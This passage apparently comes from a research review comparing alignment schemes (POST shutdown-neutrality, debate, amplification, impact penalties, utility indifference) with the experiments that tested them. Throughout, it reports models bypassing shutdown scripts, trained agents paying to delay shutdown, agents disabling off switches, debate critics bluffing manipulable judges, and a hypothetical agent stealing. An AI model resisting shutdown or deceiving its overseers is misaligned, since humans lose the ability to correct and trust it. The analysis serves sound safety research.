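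Researchers disagree about whether language models trained without such a scheme resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes tests in which some leading models bypassed a shutdown script to finish a task, and others in which clearer instructions made models comply. The models' bypassing of the script may therefore partly reflect confusion about what people wanted.

Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds. They then gave it 100 questions in which it could influence a human overseer to shut it down later. In one question, leaving the overseer alone gave a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer changed the chances to 25% and 75%, but reduced the coins to 8 and 30. This raised the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, even though the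 model would get fewer coins whether shutdown came early or late. A model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained with DReST.

A July 2026 revision of the study used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and more varied questions. The team trained both models on 2,048 questions from 40 task families. Each question offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run, with no uncertainty about the results. On new task families, both models almost always avoided the bad runs and split their choices almost evenly between the good ones. Before training, Qwen had given the long runs a probability of 99.5%.

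The more important test used 500 questions with uncertain outcomes, which the models had not seen in training. Influencing the time of shutdown always raised the expected score overall but lowered it for any given shutdown time, so a model following the no-payment rule would not do it.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Questions where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
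|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

Training roughly halved the probability of influencing shutdown, but in theory it should be zero. By Thornley's definition, a model that influences shutdown 30% of the time doesn't prefer to leave it alone. If each model's probability applied independently to every new opportunity, Qwen would have about a 3% chance of getting through ten of them without interfering, and Llama about 8%.

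The sharper fall in the last column shows that leaving shutdown alone became the more likely choice on almost every question, so the remaining probability of interfering is spread across many questions rather than concentrated in a few. A model that always gave its most likely answer would hardly ever interfere. However, models in ordinary use often choose among their possible answers at random, and the remaining 23% or 30% probability would then still lead to interference.

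Qwen went from above 50% to well below it, and Llama started below 50% and fell further. A general increase in randomness would have moved both models towards 50%, so it can't fully explain the result. But the comparison is with the models before any extra training, not with models trained for equally long on an ordinary reward. Some of the change could therefore come from fine-tuning on this kind of question, whatever the reward.

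Further tests suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved its score at each length, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference to those scores. Both responses fit the theory. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at each length. That may reassure an operator, but it looks more like a general aversion to affecting shutdown than the no-payment rule. The theory assumes that competent agents will follow the rule once they choose randomly between lengths. These models chose almost perfectly randomly but followed the rule only in part. They may be too weak to count as competent in Thornley's sense, or random choice may lead to the rule less dependably than he argues.

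### What the agent gives up

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad objects that the usefulness score leaves out one of the main ways an agent can be useful, which is by continuing to work. He compares a POST agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

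Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short round or 4 in a long one. A perfectly neutral and useful agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always extends the round collects 4. If the long round offers 1,000 coins instead, the averages are 501 and 1,000. The neutral agent has a usefulness of 1 in both cases, so the number of coins it gives up can grow without limit and never affect its score. It loses at most half of what it could have had when there are two equally likely lengths, but could lose nearly 90% when there are ten. The gains of 11% and 18% in Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds are measured on the same relative score, so they don't resolve this problem.

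Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from what people usually mean by usefulness. Scoring agents on total coins would favour those that prefer longer runs, which is the preference the researchers are trying to remove. They plan to train agents to follow the no-payment rule and measure how much those agents achieve overall.

Thornley's defence is that deployed agents will face lotteries, and that a neutral agent can handle most of them well. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it can't change its chances of being shut down at any given time. Someone who believed this about their own death would still save money and look both ways before crossing the road. The agent can take the same care, because only a shutdown signal, not damage from a passing car, counts as the end of a run.

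An agent trained this way can also invest. Suppose it can earn $1 for its user immediately, or earn nothing now and $3 in the next step if it is still running. If it gives one-step and two-step runs equal weight, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Designers can change the weights to reflect how likely each length is. This is an advantage over compensation, which makes an agent plan as if it will never be shut down, even when shutdown is very likely.

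Another of Thornley's examples supports Thorstad. An agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Working gives it a 99% chance of continuing, and stealing only 1%. Working is therefore worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down, and it would do the same if the later earnings were $1 million.

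Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. If it then values the stolen $2 at nothing, working is better at both lengths. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but people have to notice each kind of recklessness, and retraining doesn't undo harm already done.

How much an agent loses by ignoring its influence on when it is shut down will depend on its job. An assistant that summarises documents for a fixed hour loses almost nothing. An agent that manages a business for years, and keeps its position only if it treats customers well, loses one of its reasons to treat them well.

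## Where the gaps arose and how the cases differ

The last row is the successor to utility indifference, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

| Scheme | Intended property | Main stand-in | Trained behaviour | Where the gap arose | Repair | Price of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both debaters are honest | A weaker language model as judge | Better solutions, but a critic that bluffs | Long, emphatic critiques swayed the judge | Word limits on critiques | The critic can't fully explain subtle errors |
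| Iterated amplification | The model stays as trustworthy as the person it learns from | A program that splits questions | Solved toy tasks, but errors built up in book summaries | Nobody measured trustworthiness, and later steps kept earlier errors | Outside checks on subtasks | Needs the known answers the scheme was meant to do without |
| Assistance games | Helps with a hidden goal and accepts shutdown | A simulated person | Useful help, with shutdown untested | Standard RL didn't learn to infer the goal | Predicting the goal separately from planning | Needs the true goals during training |
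| Impact penalties | No needless side effects | Arbitrary goals in place of people's values | Fewer side effects, but some agents disabled their off switch | Faulty baselines and delayed effects | Planning several steps ahead | Needs an accurate model of the world |
| Utility indifference | Neither seeks nor avoids interruption | A gridworld cell that sometimes stops the agent | One algorithm ignored interruptions, another disabled them | On-policy learning counts interruptions as losses | Off-policy learning | The agent also ignores its own lapses |
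| POST | Won't pay to change when it is shut down | Written choices about shutdown | Chose run lengths almost evenly, but still sometimes paid to delay shutdown | Random choice only partly produced the no-payment rule | Training on the rule itself (planned) | Gives up the benefits of running longer |

### Four kinds of gap

Most of these gaps arose in one of four ways: an assumption about the person or judge was false, a guarantee held only at an optimum that training did not reach, an experiment measured something other than the promised property, or a fix removed a condition that the theory needed.

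False assumptions about the judge did the most damage in debate. The theory assumes an unbiased judge, but length and tone could sway the judges in the 2026 training runs. Assistance games have the same weakness when their model of the human is wrong. Suh and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with a role-playing user, and it was no more popular with real people than an untrained one.

The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) is the clearest case of a training algorithm failing to find the optimum. The assistant learned to help only after they changed the algorithm while keeping the reward the same.

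A less clear case is *When Debate Fails* (2026), in which Guan and Hou trained small Llama models to play both roles in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments, on the QuALITY reading test. They trained the estimator to match the verdicts of stronger language models, which stood in for the person who judges the last subclaim, and trained the prover by RL. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its probabilities were often close to 50%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. Many of the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

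The evidence is too weak to support Guan and Hou's claim that these failures are structural and don't come merely from the models' small size. The prover hardly moved from its starting policy, so the experiment shows little about how a prover behaves once it has learned to play. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and needed four days for 120 rounds of training, and the debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. The verdicts at the end of each debate were also noisy. The case therefore fits two kinds of gap, because training didn't reach the optimum and the judge was less reliable than the theory assumes.

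Many experiments measured something other than the property the scheme promised. Laidlaw and colleagues tested helpfulness but not shutdown, and Christiano and colleagues (2018) tested accuracy but not whether trustworthiness survives training. Carro and colleagues (2026) instructed debaters to treat winning as their primary objective and forbade them to concede. Such a study can show whether judges find the truth, but not whether debaters would choose to tell it. These are gaps in the evidence, and the promised property may or may not hold.

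Repairs that drop a condition of the theory are harder to notice, because measured performance usually improves. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for its own actions, it built slightly more, but the setup no longer had the shared reward that the theory depends on. Prover-estimator debate similarly leaves out cross-examination, and Buhl and colleagues note that a prover could again define a term differently in different subclaims without being caught.

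The main debate experiment of Kenton and colleagues (2026) also had two kinds of gap. Its judge could be manipulated, and rewarding the critic only for rejections dropped the original condition that both sides should be rewarded for honesty.

Impact penalties fit none of the four kinds of gap well. The agent that took sushi off a conveyor belt had no judge to mislead, and it was doing what its penalty rewarded. The penalty defined side effects wrongly, so better training would only have made the agent interfere more reliably. Utility indifference has the same fault when it allows an agent to dismantle its own shutdown mechanism for parts. These cases need a fifth kind, in which the formal property is not the one people wanted.

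POST is also hard to classify. The language models in the July 2026 tests came close to the optimum that the theorem covers. They fell short at the next step, from random choice to the no-payment rule. The theory predicts this step but does not fully prove it.

### How the settings differ

| Scheme | Where researchers tested it | Who played the person or judge | Were right answers or true goals known? | Did stronger models do better? |
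|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Reading, mathematics, programming, factual questions | People and language models | Yes | Often, if the judge was also capable |
| Iterated amplification | Toy tasks, books, games | Programs, people and language models | Usually, but not for books | No clear test |
| Assistance games | Minecraft, conversation | Simulated people in training, real people in tests | Yes in Minecraft | Larger simulated users helped only after training on real messages |
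| Impact penalties | Gridworlds, SafeLife | Nobody | Yes | No test |
| Utility indifference | Gridworlds | Programs | Yes | No test |
| POST | Gridworlds, written choices | Nobody | Yes | No clean comparison |

The setting partly determines which gaps can appear. In a gridworld, a program computes the reward exactly, so failures usually come from the definition or the learning algorithm. In language-model experiments, the reward often comes from a judge, and many failures involve the judge. Impact penalties may look free of judge problems only because nobody has trained a language model with an impact penalty. The penalty would require an estimate of how much an action changes the world, and if another model supplied that estimate, the agent could learn to mislead that model.

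Evidence on stronger models comes mainly from debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found some evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more capable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extended their work to logic and mathematics and found that debate beat consultancy only when the weak judge was above a capability threshold. The original theory also predicted a threshold, but this result doesn't show whether people would be above it when the debaters are far more capable than they are.

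Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers, though the schemes are intended for tasks without them. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a real task had known answers, developers would simply train on them. Researchers need known answers to measure whether a scheme works, but arguments about a mathematics problem can also appeal to a fixed truth. On a question of taste or research strategy, a persuasive bad argument may be much harder to tell from a good one.

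### A list written beforehand

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues (2025) lists what would have to be true for debate training to justify trust. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One copy gives advice but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does one or two weeks' worth of human work, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

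The sketch divides its four main claims into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. It also lists "defeaters", facts that would make the evidence insufficient.

Debate is meant for questions where nobody can directly check that the system's answers are correct. The argument for honesty therefore relies on an imaginary process called M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on every path. Running M would take far too much computation, so the developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. The second part requires that step-by-step argument can establish the relevant truths, that the judges have no large systematic bias, and that small changes in their judgements don't alter the result. The first of these conditions may fail for a researcher's sense of which experiment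 is promising, because that sense comes from experience and may be impossible to defend step by step.

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence blank in two places. They have no support yet for the stability requirement. They also think exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle on the wrong equilibrium, but they describe this view as mostly a hunch.

The fourth claim, that the remaining errors are tolerable, depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in a run and how many it would need to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.5% of them are bad, which is ten on average. If sabotaging a research paper takes 50 bad actions, there is a wide margin, but if it takes five, the argument fails. The average can also be misleading, because an agent that behaved perfectly in 199 runs and badly throughout the 200th would have the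 same error rate. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors in any single run.

Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind want debate experiments with human judges to find out whether people are above the threshold at which debate helps. They also want tests, judged by human experts, on work where AI may surpass people, such as complex programs. They report that in an early attempt, Rein (2024) had language models debate about code before judges who couldn't program, with mostly negative results. Finally, they call for theory that describes human judges and trusted language models more realistically than complexity theory does.

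They intend debate only to correct faulty rewards. Other methods have to deal with a model that learned from good rewards but pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. Even a completely successful debate experiment would therefore leave unaddressed one of the two sources of misalignment they identify.

Kenton and colleagues have since trained debaters under a weaker judge on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement, and Carro and colleagues have used human judges. But no published experiment appears to combine trained debaters, human judges and questions without known answers.

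### Would the lists have caught the failures?

Checking the designs against published work would have caught several of these gaps. Shah and colleagues note that reward models tend to prefer longer answers, and warn that language models may need extra training before they can judge debates. A year later, long critiques ruined the preliminary runs at the same company. The debate sketch requires both debaters to be honest at equilibrium, and anyone who checked the critic's reward against that requirement would have expected bluffing. The sketch also expresses doubt that ordinary training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time. Its only evidence that this is possible is that computers can quickly solve games small enough to store in a table, and a debate between language models is too large for that.

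Irving and colleagues gave some of these warnings in the original debate paper in 2018. They wrote that no theory shows self-play works for all games, and that training could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned.

But a list can include the right heading and still emphasize the wrong danger. For the model that simulates human judges, the main risk described in the sketch is that it might deliberately misrepresent what people would say. The judge in the Gemini experiment was easy to sway, not deliberately deceptive.

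Lists also tend to miss mistakes in items that seem settled. The sketch requires a proof that the debate protocol works, and the first version of prover-estimator debate had one, but its main theorem contained an error. A list for utility indifference would have required an off-policy algorithm, and Rainbow would have met that requirement even without the code change that Leike and colleagues (2017) found it needed.

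The timing of a safety case also matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for concentrating on arguments made after development to justify deployment. Safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch was at least written early enough to influence research. A developer who wrote the same list after training could discover that the critic's reward was wrong, but by then the critic would have learned to bluff.

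### Three readings of the evidence

One explanation is that the engineering is immature. Kenton and colleagues take this view of debate. They see substantial promise in it and think different protocols, or better rules for the judge, may stop the critic's tricks. Several failures did have specific technical causes and went away when researchers addressed them, and the Minecraft assistant is the best example.

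Researchers needed known answers to tell which repairs worked. Without them, the critic in the preliminary runs with unlimited critiques could have seemed to be doing its job well. Kenton and colleagues suggest that on tasks without clear answers, researchers could instead use a more powerful model kept out of training. That would help them compare protocols on today's smaller models, but nobody will have a more powerful model to check the most powerful one. A better judge would also only delay the problem if, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it.

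A second explanation, illustrated by Guan and Hou, is that the theories idealise the wrong things. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a game doesn't show that gradual changes to a neural network will make it honest. On this view, alignment theory should start from what training does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose such a theory in *Alignment via Generalization*. They replace the single reward with many specific requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others it has never encountered.

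A self-driving car that imitates people can raise its average score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better while becoming worse at avoiding rare hazards. If ordinary driving and hazard avoidance are separate requirements, a better score on ordinary driving can't make up for a failure on hazards. Separate requirements would also help with the gridworld scores of Leike and colleagues, in which reaching the goal counted for far more than leaving the off switch alone.

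The theory gives a definite price for checking. Let u be a system's average loss on a requirement and τ the highest acceptable loss, both between 0 and 1. The penalty is (u − τ)² if u exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. To estimate the difference between the average penalty on all requirements and on those used in training, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

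new requirements and test 1/ε examples of each, plus as many examples again from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples in total.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the system was trained, which is an advantage over theorems about optimal play. But it assumes that the new requirements are a random sample from a collection that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing this collection is an open problem. This problem resembles choosing a robot's initial probabilities in an assistance game, so this approach also idealises something important.

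The third explanation is that the guarantees reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that researchers should first establish how serious the problem is. He discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that a script was about to shut them down. Three of the models, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction overrode all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a separate study, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

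If a sentence in the prompt can do this, training an agent to ignore the value of staying switched on seems hard to justify. But these tests used clear instructions and harmless tasks. POST is meant for agents that have ended up with the wrong goals, and they may not follow that sentence. Thorstad's argument is strongest against using POST in agents that would lose a lot of useful work, and weaker where a failure to shut down would be very harmful.

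The effect on task reward and the computing resources needed also vary too much between schemes for a general verdict. In SafeLife, an impact penalty sometimes came with more task reward. Debate training takes more steps than training with a judge alone, and giving the critic its own network would double the memory needed. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) derive a computational requirement proportional to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of pieces in each split. Going from three pieces to six multiplies this requirement by 1,024.

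Immature engineering best explains the Minecraft results. Wrong idealisations in the theory better explain the problems with debate and impact penalties. Debate judges failed in ways the theorem rules out by assumption, and the definitions of impact penalties needed repair even with ideal planning. POST is the clearest case of a loss inherent in the scheme, since the loss comes from the preference itself and better training wouldn't remove it.

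### From theorem to experiment

These cases suggest some practical rules for anyone building the next such system.

- Measure the promised property itself, even if something close to it is easier to measure.
- Write down what every player earns, then check that an honest or compliant policy would earn it. This takes minutes and would have predicted the bluffing critic.
- Test each stand-in before training against it. Guan and Hou recommend checking first that the final verdicts are reliable, then that the prover's subclaims make sense, and then training the estimator alone. Only after that should the two train together and face deliberately obfuscated arguments.
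- Don't treat a level reward as proof that learning has finished, because two players can improve at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues made earlier and later versions of their debaters play each other. The proposer stopped improving consistently about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%. This check can't detect a model that is holding back.
- Train a comparison model for equally long on an ordinary reward, which the tests of the larger POST models lacked.
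- Keep some known answers and some whole requirements out of training, and use them only for measurement.
- After every repair, go back to the proof and find the condition that the repair changed. If the proof no longer applies, the repaired system needs its own evidence of safety, even if its scores have improved.
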